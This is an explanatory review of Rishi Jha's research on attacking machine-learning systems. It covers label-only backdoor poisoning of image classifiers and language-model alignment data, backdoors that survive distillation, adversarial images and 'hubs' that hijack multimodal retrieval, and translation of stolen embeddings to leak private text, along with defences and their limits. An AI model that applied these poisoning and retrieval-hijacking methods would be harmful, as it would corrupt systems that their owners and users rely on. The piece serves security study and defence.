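# What Rishi Jha's research implies for securing embedding-based and agentic AI

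## Jha's threat models, and the case of poisoned training labels

Rishi Jha is a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning systems. He is a doctoral student at Cornell University under Vitaly Shmatikov and took his earlier degrees at the University of Washington, according to Microsoft's *Rishi Jha*, a profile from a 2025 research internship at the company. Two bibliographies, dblp's *Rishi D. Jha* and ML Anthology's *Jha, Rishi Dev*, list six papers between them:

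- Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, NeurIPS 2023.
- Tingwei Zhang, Jha, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, USENIX Security 2024, on altered images and sounds that match unrelated content.
- Tingwei Zhang, Fnu Suya, Jha, Collin Zhang and Shmatikov, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, preprint, December 2024, on altered items that a search system returns for many unrelated queries.
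- Harold Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, preprint, March 2025.
- Jha, Collin Zhang, Shmatikov and John X. Morris, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, preprint in May 2025, then NeurIPS 2025, on converting one model's embeddings into another's.
- Jha, Triedman, Justin Wagle and Shmatikov, *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, preprint in October 2025, then ICLR 2026.

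Tingwei Zhang is first author of two of these and Triedman of another, and Hayase shares equal credit with Jha for the label paper.

All this work depends on threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can access or change. For example, a company assistant might search the firm's files and act on what it finds. An encoder, a model that turns text, images or sound into lists of numbers, converts each file into a list called an embedding. Files with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and a vector database stores them. When an employee asks about unpaid invoices, the encoder embeds the question too, and the database returns the files with the closest embeddings. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes this scheme for text search. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

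A language model then answers using the retrieved files, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the model can also take actions, such as paying an invoice or running a script, it is an agent. Several agents that divide a task and report to one another form a multi-agent system.

An outsider who emails the company a picture and a thief who has a copy of the vector database each have access to a different part of this assistant. The label paper concerns an attacker who had access earlier, while one of the assistant's models was still being trained.

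### An attacker who supplies only labels

Suppose the assistant sorts incoming photographs with an image classifier, and the company paid outside workers to label the training pictures. A dishonest worker might want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the usual attack, someone stamps a small pattern on some training pictures of trucks and labels them "deer", so the model learns to treat the pattern as strong evidence of a deer. A worker who controls only the labels cannot change the pictures, so a company that collected its own pictures had some reason to feel safe.

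Jha and colleagues tested that belief. Their attacker fixes a trigger and a target class in advance and can change some training labels, but not the images. Two numbers measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, which the paper calls poison test accuracy, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, because a fall in clean accuracy might prompt someone to inspect the data. Flipping more labels usually raises attack success and lowers clean accuracy.

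The paper's method, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), chooses labels by imitation. Searching directly for the labels that give the best mix of the two numbers after training would require the attacker to pass gradients back through an entire training run, which is computationally infeasible.

The attacker first trains an expert model in the old way, on stamped and relabelled pictures, and saves its parameters at intervals. The company never receives this model. The attacker uses it to copy the path its parameters took.

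Next the attacker looks for labels that would push a model along the same path using clean pictures alone. These are soft labels, which give every class a probability instead of naming one class. Starting from a saved set of parameters θₖ, the attacker computes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own batch of data and arrives at θₖ₊₁. The other swaps each stamped picture for its clean version, attaches the soft labels, and arrives at φₖ₊₁. The loss compares them:

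$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

The loss is the squared distance between the two end points, divided by the squared length of the expert's step so that the large updates early in training don't dominate. It is 0 if clean pictures with doctored labels move the model exactly as the stamped pictures did, and 1 if they don't move it at all. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to lower the loss, drawing a new checkpoint at random each time.

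Crowd workers submit one class per picture, so the attacker must finally convert the soft labels to single classes. FLIP scores each picture by how far its soft label favours the best wrong class over the right one, then flips the labels of the highest-scoring pictures. Most flips relabel trucks as deer, although the rule doesn't require this. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 flips in one label set, and 1,209 flips to "deer".

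### What the experiments found

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a small image network, ResNet-32. The trigger was a faint pattern of stripes across the picture. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% |
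| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% |

Flipping 1,000 labels, 2% of the total, made the backdoor work almost every time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of images matters greatly. Relabelling 1,000 random trucks as deer worked only 16.2% of the time. Random flipping reached 94.9% success at 5,000 flips, which is every truck in the training set, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 83%. Computing a set of FLIP labels takes just under one GPU-hour, by the paper's estimate.

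The attack has limits. All three datasets in the paper contain small images, and on the hardest, Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate levelled off at about 57%. A trigger that changed only three pixels reached a success rate of 29.9% with 1,500 flipped labels.

The headline figures also assume that the attacker knows the company's training pictures, network and optimiser. Labels built with a ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on a ResNet-18, a similar network, but 40% when the user retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. Not knowing all the training pictures reduced success more. With 1,500 labels flipped, an attacker who had seen 40% of the pictures got 74.1% success, and one who had seen 20% got 21.8%. The threat model therefore fits a labelling contractor or a large group of colluding workers better than a lone crowd worker who sees a small share of the data.

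Jha and colleagues also tested three existing defences, each of which looks for suspicious examples in the internal features of a model trained on the possibly poisoned data. Two mostly failed against the stripes and a trigger of small corner patches. The third, SPECTRE, which Hayase and Oh had helped develop, uses robust statistics and kept attack success below 4% in every test.

### When the labels come from another model

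Labels can also come from a machine. In knowledge distillation, a company trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model, using those outputs as soft labels. Several researchers had proposed distillation as a defence against backdoors, since the student sees only clean pictures. The defence worked against an ordinary backdoor in the label paper's test, where the trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 0.2% on the student.

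The adapted attack, softFLIP, skips the rounding and blends each optimised soft label with the true one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the unblended labels gave 98.7% attack success at 92.97% clean accuracy. Labels with 80% of their weight on the true class still gave 86.1% success. Clean accuracy was then 93.67%, less than half a point below that of a model trained on unpoisoned labels. With 90% of the weight on the true class, success dropped to 33.6%.

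softFLIP produces labels for pictures the attacker already knows. An attacker who runs a prediction service could return these labels directly, but one who publishes a teacher for download would have to build a network that outputs them, which is harder. *BackWeak* (2025) attempts this with malicious image teachers meant to pass a backdoor to students that victims train on their own private data. A student can also acquire a backdoor from a clean teacher. Ma (2025) showed this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* by poisoning the pictures instead, choosing manipulated images that the teacher already assigned to the target class.

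### Stronger attacks, and audits of the labels

FLIP dates from 2023, and stronger label-only attacks now exist. FLIP takes the trigger as given and searches for labels. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GCB, which lets the attacker choose the trigger as well. GCB trains a generative network to find some natural variation within the classes, such as background colour, and relabels the pictures that show it most strongly. It passed 90% attack success on CIFAR-10 while lowering clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With access to only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, an attacker using GCB still reached 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP.

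GCB requires more of the attacker than FLIP does at the moment of attack. The attacker has to run each picture through the generator, together with its correct class, whereas FLIP's trigger is a fixed pattern.

Xu and colleagues also found FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's architecture, and they report that it loses over 8% of clean accuracy on average once it passes 50% success. This is considerably worse than the original paper suggests, partly because they average over six datasets, on several of which FLIP failed outright. They also tested FLIP against nine further defences, not including SPECTRE, and found that models still classified 53.2% of triggered images as the target class on average.

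Defenders have made progress too. In October 2026, Dey and Islam suspected that many defences struggle with FLIP because of the features they use. A model trained on poisoned labels adjusts its internal features to fit them, so it is poorly suited to checking those same labels. To test this, they kept one simple check fixed and changed only the features it used. The check counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label.

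They scored the check by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On an attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with the poisoned model's features and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without the labels. With features from the victim's network design trained on clean labels, it scored 0.995. No real defender would have that clean-label model, but the result shows that the check failed because of the poisoned labels rather than the network design.

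Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained. Their best audit compares each picture's DINOv2 features with the average for every class. On the truck-to-deer attack, it deleted 2,981 pictures and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE cut the rate to about 1%, but it deleted 10,000 pictures and requires a full training run first. The audit worked less well against three attacks on more similar classes, such as dogs and cats, leaving a success rate of about 24%. SPECTRE left 51% on dog-to-cat.

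When Dey and Islam let an attacker who knew about the class-average audit choose flips that would look ordinary to it, the audit caught 1.4% of them. The simpler neighbour count, which had done worse in the earlier comparisons, caught 58.5%. Neither audit was enough to protect the trained model, because deleting the examples it flagged lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points.

The study covers one dataset, one network and one working trigger. DINOv2 also already handles CIFAR-10 images very well, so the method might do worse on medical scans or satellite images. Still, the practical advice to judge a label audit by the retrained model seems sound. On the dog-to-cat attack, a standard label-checking method had a slightly better AUROC than the class-average audit, but the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after retraining, compared with 25.7% for the class-average audit.

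### The authors' lesson, and language and embedding models

Jha and colleagues conclude that controlling the training images does not guarantee protection against a backdoor. They recommend that people who buy labels or distil a shared model screen their data with SPECTRE, even when every image is clean.

Nobody seems to have repeated this attack on a language model or an embedding model, using labels alone to plant a backdoor whose trigger was fixed in advance. The closest of several similar results comes from distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored language models on ordinary instructions and found attack success below 6% in every student. The triggers were rare words that hardly ever occurred in the distillation data. With triggers made of common words that seldom appear together, success in the students rose to about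 60%.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a trigger of this kind to make teachers refuse requests, then compared ways of distilling them. Students trained on the teacher's written text refused at most 3% of triggered prompts. Students trained on ordinary instructions to match the teacher's full probabilities, the counterpart of soft labels, refused between 19% and 85.5%, though they had seen no backdoor examples. As with softFLIP, clean inputs did not stop the backdoor from transferring. But the attacker in both studies had trained the teacher on triggered text, which takes far more access than supplying labels.

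Language models also learn from human labels when annotators mark which of two answers is better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can only flip those labels, and shows how to get the same effect with fewer flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves for a simplified class of models that one flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters, so an attacker can choose flips greedily. Both attacks shift the model's general preferences and need no trigger. *GREAT* (2025) plants a backdoor at this stage, but its attacker edits the prompts as well as the preferences. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could plant false facts and insecure coding habits by writing prompts and voting answers up or down, so this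 attack also goes beyond labels.

The closest case for embeddings is *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), an attack on CLIP, an encoder that learns from pairs of images and captions. The attacker adds pairs that match images of a chosen class with captions about other subjects, each ending in a trigger phrase. A later search that contains the phrase should then return images of that class. The captions play the same role as labels in FLIP, but the attacker has to write the trigger into them and insert new pairs into the training data.

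## Images and sounds that deceive search and retrieval systems

The outsider who emails the company a picture must deceive a finished encoder that nobody has tampered with. In two papers, Jha and co-authors measured how much such an outsider can do by altering a picture or sound.

Both papers describe attacks on multimodal encoders, which put pictures, sounds and text into one embedding space. A photo of a dog, a recording of barking and the words "a photo of a dog" should get similar embeddings, so that a typed query can find a picture or a sound.

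### Giving a picture a false meaning

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, start with any picture x and any target text y. They look for a small change to the picture, δ, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\ \theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here θ stands for the encoder's image and text halves. The loss is 0 at a perfect match. ε caps the change to every pixel value, usually at 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so that a person still sees the original picture. To make an adversarial illusion, the attacker works out how each pixel affects the loss, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats this up to 7,500 times.

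The attack uses a standard optimisation method, which earlier attackers had mostly used against one particular classifier or chatbot, but aims it at the embedding. An image generator, a search engine and a classifier that share an encoder all receive the same list of numbers for a picture, so one altered picture misleads all of them, including applications the attacker doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that describes photographs aloud. The tool accepts no text, but an attacker can choose a sentence and alter a photograph so that the tool treats it as having that meaning.

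They tested ImageBind, a public encoder, on 100 photographs, each paired with a random wrong label. Correctly matched pictures and labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, so an attacker doesn't need a high score to beat them. The illusions averaged 0.96 at the standard cap on pixel changes, and a classifier using the embeddings gave the attacker's label every time. Even when each pixel value could change by at most one step, the illusions averaged 0.57 and fooled the classifier 93% of the time.

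The illusions also worked against image generation. When the researchers generated new images from the illusions' embeddings, a separate classifier gave 64% of them the attacker's label. It gave images generated from unaltered photographs their correct label only 42% of the time. With a moderate cap on the alterations, ImageBind also gave all the altered sound clips the attacker's label, although its developers had never trained it on pairs of sounds and texts.

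### Attacking an encoder from outside

These results assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder. Companies often sell access to an encoder without releasing it, so Zhang and colleagues also made illusions using public encoders and tested them on other encoders. Illusions made with a single public encoder worked 88% to 100% of the time on a target with a similar architecture and at most 1% of the time on the others. They then optimised each picture against two versions of the public encoder CLIP at once, a vision transformer and a ResNet. These illusions fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP, another public encoder, 90% of the time.

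But the targets were closely related to the stand-ins, since ImageBind extends a CLIP vision transformer and AudioCLIP extends a CLIP ResNet. The 90% figure also comes from a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, and the illusions didn't transfer to the finished version. An attacker can design one picture to work against several likely families of encoder, but still has to guess the right ones.

If the owner allows queries, the attacker can instead try random changes and keep those that raise the similarity. This fooled Amazon's commercial Titan encoder in 30% of 50 attempts. Starting the search from illusions made on public encoders raised the rate to 42%, with each picture taking about 18,000 queries and costing a little over a dollar. Only 3% of those starting illusions worked on Titan without further queries.

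The Titan illusions were fairly weak, with an average similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs. That can be enough to change a classifier's answer, but attacks on other applications may need higher similarity. On ImageBind, illusions made with a short query-based search succeeded against the classifier 98% of the time but almost never controlled a generated image. After 100,000 queries per picture, 38% of the generated images got the attacker's label.

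### From one match to thousands

An illusion matches one chosen text, so an attacker who wants people to find it has to guess what they will search for. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) avoid this guesswork by exploiting a known fault of search systems. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some items happen to lie close to many unrelated ones. These natural hubs come up in searches where they don't belong, and they tend to form in central, crowded regions.

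The attacker makes an adversarial hub by aiming for such a region on purpose. They collect sample queries, scale each query's embedding to length 1, and average the results. Then they alter a picture as before, using this average as the target instead of a single text.

Suppose two unrelated queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each query. An ordinary picture might have a similarity of about 0.29 to its own caption, because most of its embedding lies in directions where caption embeddings have very small components. A picture crafted to have the average as its embedding would therefore outrank the correct picture for each query.

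The advantage is smaller with thousands of real queries, but it remains. In ImageBind, the average caption embedding had a mean similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions, and a picture altered to match that average reached 0.392. Unaltered pictures had a similarity of 0.311 to their own captions.

The main test ran 25,000 captions as search queries against 5,000 photographs. One hub, made from 100 random captions, ranked first for 21,136 of the queries, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. After the attack, the correct photograph came first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%. It still appeared in the top ten for 79.8%, compared with 81.0% before, because a single hub takes up only one place. For an assistant that reads ten results per question, the hub's content is probably a bigger danger than the loss of the right answer.

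Searching with a picture instead of text is harder to attack. In these embedding spaces, pictures are closer to other pictures than to text, so the genuine matches are stronger. Among 200 bird photographs, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of picture queries, but it reached the top ten for 87.7%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same bird test on a demonstration image-search system from Pinecone, a vector database company. The system used a proprietary variant of CLIP, and the attacker had only a public version. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. The attack can therefore work on a company's software even when the attacker has no copy of its encoder. The result is weaker evidence about a customer's live database, which might hold millions of items.

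As with illusions, transfer depended on how closely the encoders were related. In text searches, hubs made on three encoders and tested on a fourth ranked first about 77% of the time when the fourth was ImageBind or the CLIP vision transformer, but at most 0.2% of the time when it was either of the other two. The attacker's sample queries also mattered, with hubs made from video captions ranking first for 35.8% of the photo captions and hubs made from text about birds ranking first for 4.8%.

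### Hubs for a single subject

A hub that comes up for every query is easy to notice, so an attacker can instead average only the queries about one subject. Zhang and colleagues made some hubs that targeted all captions containing a chosen word, and others that targeted a cluster of captions with similar embeddings, such as captions about outdoor adventures.

They then applied QB-Norm, a defence against natural hubs. QB-Norm keeps a bank of typical queries, records which items come top for them, and adjusts those items' scores to stop them from dominating. The table shows how often each kind of hub ranked first for the queries it targeted:

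| Target of the hub | No defence | With QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Queries containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| One cluster of similar queries | 100.0% | 95.3% |

QB-Norm stopped the universal hub but largely missed the cluster hubs, because few queries in a general bank concern any one subject. It also made the cluster hubs harder to notice. The share of unrelated queries for which they ranked first fell from 8.6% to 0.1%, so almost nobody outside the targeted subject would have seen them.

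Even against universal hubs, full protection requires the operator to recompute the adjustments whenever someone adds an item. Otherwise, a new hub goes unchecked until the next update. With a variant of the defence that needs less computation, the universal hub still reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

### Cleaning the input, or hardening the encoder

Other defences try to remove the alteration before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression cut the illusions' success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but it rose back to 88% once the attacker accounted for the compression.

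A more ambitious approach is to train an encoder with a mathematical guarantee that any two pictures within some distance δ of each other get similar embeddings. In the illusions paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that no value of δ is right. They measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range. In one of their examples, a change larger than 0.3 leaves a picture looking much the same, so a δ of 0.3 or less would let an attacker make changes that people overlook. In another, a change smaller than 0.3 makes the picture show something different, so a δ of 0.3 or more would force the encoder to treat different pictures as the same.

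This is a good argument against expecting one pixel limit to capture what a picture means, but guarantees over smaller distances can still be useful. The standard cap in these experiments is about 0.06 on the same scale, and a strong guarantee at that distance would block the attacks as the researchers ran them. The guarantee would have to keep the embedding from shifting much, because genuine matches are so weak that even a modest shift could let an illusion score higher. Zhang and colleagues knew of no multimodal encoder in use with any such guarantee.

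*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, November 2025) proposes cleaning pictures with a generative model. The best version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and redraws it with some randomness. The method redraws each picture ten times, passes every copy through the encoder and the application, and takes a majority vote on the answers.

They tested this on images generated from ImageBind embeddings. Without the defence, the attacker's label came first for 62% of the illusions and was in the top five for 90%. The defence cut these figures to 0% and 2%. With it, the correct label came first for 43% and was in the top five for 68%, about the same as for unaltered images with no defence.

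Plain JPEG compression also cut attack success to 0% and 2% in Akbarian and colleagues' comparison, which makes the new method's drop less impressive. The new method's advantage was in recovering the correct label, and much of that advantage seems to come from the vote. A single redrawing recovered the correct label 22% of the time, compared with 25% for JPEG and 32% for randomly shifting and rotating the picture. Voting over several randomly shifted copies might therefore do well too, but they don't report that test.

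Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and optimised through the autoencoder, although elsewhere in the paper they assume the attacker cannot do this. After 3,000 steps, most illusions were still below 0.19 similarity to their target, while attacks on the unprotected encoder generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. This is better evidence than the original JPEG result. However, they attribute the defence's success partly to the autoencoder disrupting the gradients that guide the attack. An attacker can search without gradients, as the Titan experiment showed, and they report no such attack on their defence.

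### Scanning an index for hubs

An operator can also look for hubs already in the database. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Cisco scanner that does this. It runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item appears near the top of the results, and flags items whose counts are far above the median. It also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated topics, which is unusual for a legitimate document. In Cisco's announcement, Chang, Habler and Narajala say the scanner supports FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate, and advise users to scan flagged documents for malicious content.

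Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. In a collection of financial text, the scanner ranked all five planted hubs in the top five.

Subject-specific hubs were again harder to find. The researchers planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless items that came up for all kinds of queries. A general scan flagged only the harmless items. When the researchers limited the sample queries to the targeted subject, the scan found all ten hubs. An operator would therefore need to scan subject by subject, and a hub on an unchecked subject could go unnoticed.

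Habler and colleagues optimised the planted embeddings directly, without making pictures or documents that would produce them, so a real file might make a weaker hub with a lower score. They also ran the scanner on a million ordinary web passages, which all scored below 10, and compared this with scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs from the earlier, much smaller collections. The experiment therefore measures false alarms at that scale better than it measures detection. They leave attackers who try to evade the scanner for future work.

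Li (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, is less optimistic about detection. Li's attack inserts a few embeddings near the centre of a database, a region that is normally almost empty. Li reports that these malicious entries appeared in up to 99.85% of top-ten results. Methods for reducing natural hubs either made searches much less accurate or gave little protection, and a detection-based defence worked against only some versions of the attack.

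### What carries over to text

Zhang and colleagues conclude in the illusions paper that systems shouldn't trust third-party content, because any of it could be adversarial. That advice applies equally to RAG systems that store only text, but the success rates in the two papers are harder to generalize to those systems.

Text is harder to manipulate than images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to change text by whole words, which leaves a visible trace. Slides from NTT (2026), the Japanese telecoms company, note that the gradient methods used to find image hubs cannot be applied directly to text. In the hubness paper, Zhang and colleagues write that poisoned documents often contain unnatural phrasing, which makes them easier to detect.

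Text-only search, like picture-to-picture search, compares items of the same kind. If the two behave alike, a single universal hub should do less damage in text-only search than in the caption experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on text-only RAG often need many documents. Some of these attacks, including the one in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, involve grouping the existing documents by similarity and writing one malicious document for each group. Attacks on a single subject therefore seem more likely than a universal hub to carry over to text-only search.

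Hubs can be made of ordinary text. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) found a single text that matched many photographs at least as well as captions written by people. They showed a similar weakness in a system for scoring translations in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text* (2026), where one fixed text scored higher than a translation model's individual translations of each sentence. Neither experiment involved a text query retrieving a text document, but both show that an attacker can create a hub even when limited to whole words.

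The financial-text test of Cisco's scanner is closer to text-only RAG. It used Qwen3-0.6B, a newer encoder than the ones in Jha's papers, and the planted hubs stood out clearly from the legitimate documents. But in that test the hub embeddings were written straight into the database. An attacker who can only submit documents would also have to find text that produces such embeddings.

A company is more directly exposed if its assistant stores pictures alongside text, because an employee's typed question could retrieve an altered picture. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the hub was retrieved, and left for future research how it affects a multimodal RAG system's answers.

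## Recovering private information from stolen embeddings

A thief who copies a company's vector database gets lists of numbers instead of documents. If the thief also has the encoder, they can embed guesses at the text and see which embeddings are close to the stolen ones. Without the encoder, the numbers look useless, because two encoders usually give the same text completely different embeddings.

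In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who has a large set of embeddings but no texts, cannot query the encoder, and knows nothing about its design. The thief knows only the kind of data and its language, such as English text, but can freely use another encoder. The plan is to convert the stolen embeddings into that second encoder's space, a step called embedding translation, and then apply tools that work only with a known encoder.

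### Why translation might be possible

The plan depends on a conjecture that Minyoung Huh and colleagues made in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common structure, even when some networks learn from images and others from text.

If one encoder places invoices near receipts and far from lunch invitations, a second encoder should produce a similar arrangement, even though it uses different coordinates, because both arrangements reflect what the texts mean. Similarly, someone with two unlabelled maps of the same city, one of them rotated, could line them up by the pattern of the streets.

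In a stronger version, Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge so closely that a translator can learn to convert one network's embeddings into another's without matched pairs, meaning embeddings of the same text from both networks.

### How vec2vec learns to translate

Their method, vec2vec, trains on the stolen embeddings and on embeddings that the thief makes from unrelated texts with the known encoder. An input adapter A₁ moves a stolen embedding x into a shared space, a common network T processes it, and an output adapter B₂ moves the result into the known encoder's space:

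$$F_1(x) = B_2(T(A_1(x)))$$

A second translator, F₂, goes the other way. Since there are no correct translations to copy, vec2vec relies on four losses.

The adversarial loss uses discriminators, networks trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. Training the translator against them stops it from producing embeddings that no real text would have. Other discriminators push the two encoders' embeddings to overlap in the shared space. This loss alone doesn't ensure that a translation keeps the text's meaning, because the translator could still turn every medical note into a believable embedding of a football report.

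The reconstruction loss sends an embedding into the shared space and straight back to its own, and penalises any difference. This keeps the shared space from discarding information. The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a round trip through the other encoder's space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \mathbb{E}\,\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2$$

Here y is an embedding from the known encoder. The loss discourages the translator from mapping two different notes to the same embedding, because translating that embedding back couldn't recover both. But the translator could still swap medical notes with football reports, then reverse the swap when translating back. The distance-preservation loss discourages this kind of scrambling by penalizing changes in the similarities between pairs of embeddings.

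On one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the distance-preservation loss or the shared-space discriminators reduced this to 0%.

### How good the translations are

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, with no passage used for both encoders. To test a translation, they checked whether the closest to it of 8,192 candidate embeddings from the target encoder belonged to the same text.

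When the two text encoders had different backbones (the pretrained networks that developers turn into encoders), the closest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity to the correct embedding was between 0.74 and 0.87.

The highest similarity in the main results, 0.92, came from translating Stella embeddings into GTE's space. Both encoders are built on BERT, and their embeddings matched 100% of the time without translation, probably because both encoders kept much of BERT's coordinate system. Pairs with different backbones are therefore a better test of the method, since their untranslated embeddings matched no more often than chance. The method also worked with Qwen, a much larger and newer encoder, finding the correct match among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time in both directions.

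Accuracy fell on unfamiliar material. When the embedding models had different backbones, the same translators matched 53% to 100% of tweets but only 1% to 60% of medical records.

Even these tests gave the thief an advantage, because the translators had already trained on a million Wikipedia-style passages embedded by the victim's encoder. A thief with a hospital's database would have only the hospital's embeddings from that encoder, and would have to align them with whatever texts they could collect. The experiments don't show how well vec2vec works when the two collections cover different subjects.

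### What the translations reveal

A correct match doesn't by itself reveal a document, because a real thief has no set of candidates that includes the right answer. Jha and colleagues therefore measured leakage separately, in two ways.

Attribute inference starts with a list of possible labels. The thief embeds each label with the known encoder and picks those closest to the translated document. For medical records the list had 2,673 disease descriptions, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten closest was correct. The table gives the range of success rates across encoder pairs:

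| Embeddings the attacker uses | Different backbones | Same backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Translated with vec2vec | 9–36% | 36–90% |
| Stolen, without translation | 3–20% | 40–98% |
| Made with the same encoder as the labels | 76–100% | 96–100% |

Translating the stolen embeddings usually helped when the backbones differed, but an attacker who had the right encoder did far better. When the backbones matched, translation gave worse results for every pair than using the stolen embeddings as they were.

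The more ambitious goal of embedding inversion is to reconstruct the text. Jha and colleagues applied an existing inversion tool to translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. The answer was yes for up to 80% of emails, depending on the encoder pair.

This is a low bar. For example, one email said that an expense report was ready for approval, and the reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement". That could still help someone searching for confidential deals, but it reveals much less than the email itself. The researchers also don't report how often GPT-4o would count a reconstruction of a different Enron email as a success, so a few of the successes may be lucky guesses based on common office topics.

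### Limits of the original method

Training was unreliable when the encoders were unrelated. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results. A thief couldn't pick the best run by accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires matched pairs. The thief might instead look for runs whose reconstructions make sense, but the paper doesn't test this.

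The method also needs a lot of embeddings. For one encoder pair, with a million embeddings from the known encoder, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 stolen embeddings and 81% with 50,000. Accuracy with CLIP, the image-and-text encoder, peaked at 35% when translating into CLIP's space and at 72% when translating out of it. It was close to zero in both directions for two of the five text encoders.

### A faster and more reliable translator

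Five months later, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed many of these limits. Dar guessed that the two spaces differ by little more than a rotation, which would make adversarial training unnecessary.

The method, also called mini-vec2vec, sorts each collection into 20 clusters of similar embeddings and measures how similar the clusters are to one another. If one cluster in the first space is close to a second and far from a third, the method looks for clusters with the same pattern in the other space. It repeats this 30 times to reduce errors. It then pairs each stolen embedding with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other space whose similarities to the matched clusters are most like its own. The method finds the rotation that best fits these rough pairs, applies it, and repeatedly improves both the pairs and the rotation.

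Dar reran the main translation test and got 96% to 100% accuracy on every pair of text encoders. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Each run used about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder, so a database too small for vec2vec may still be at risk. Dar tested only translation, so the leakage figures above are still from vec2vec.

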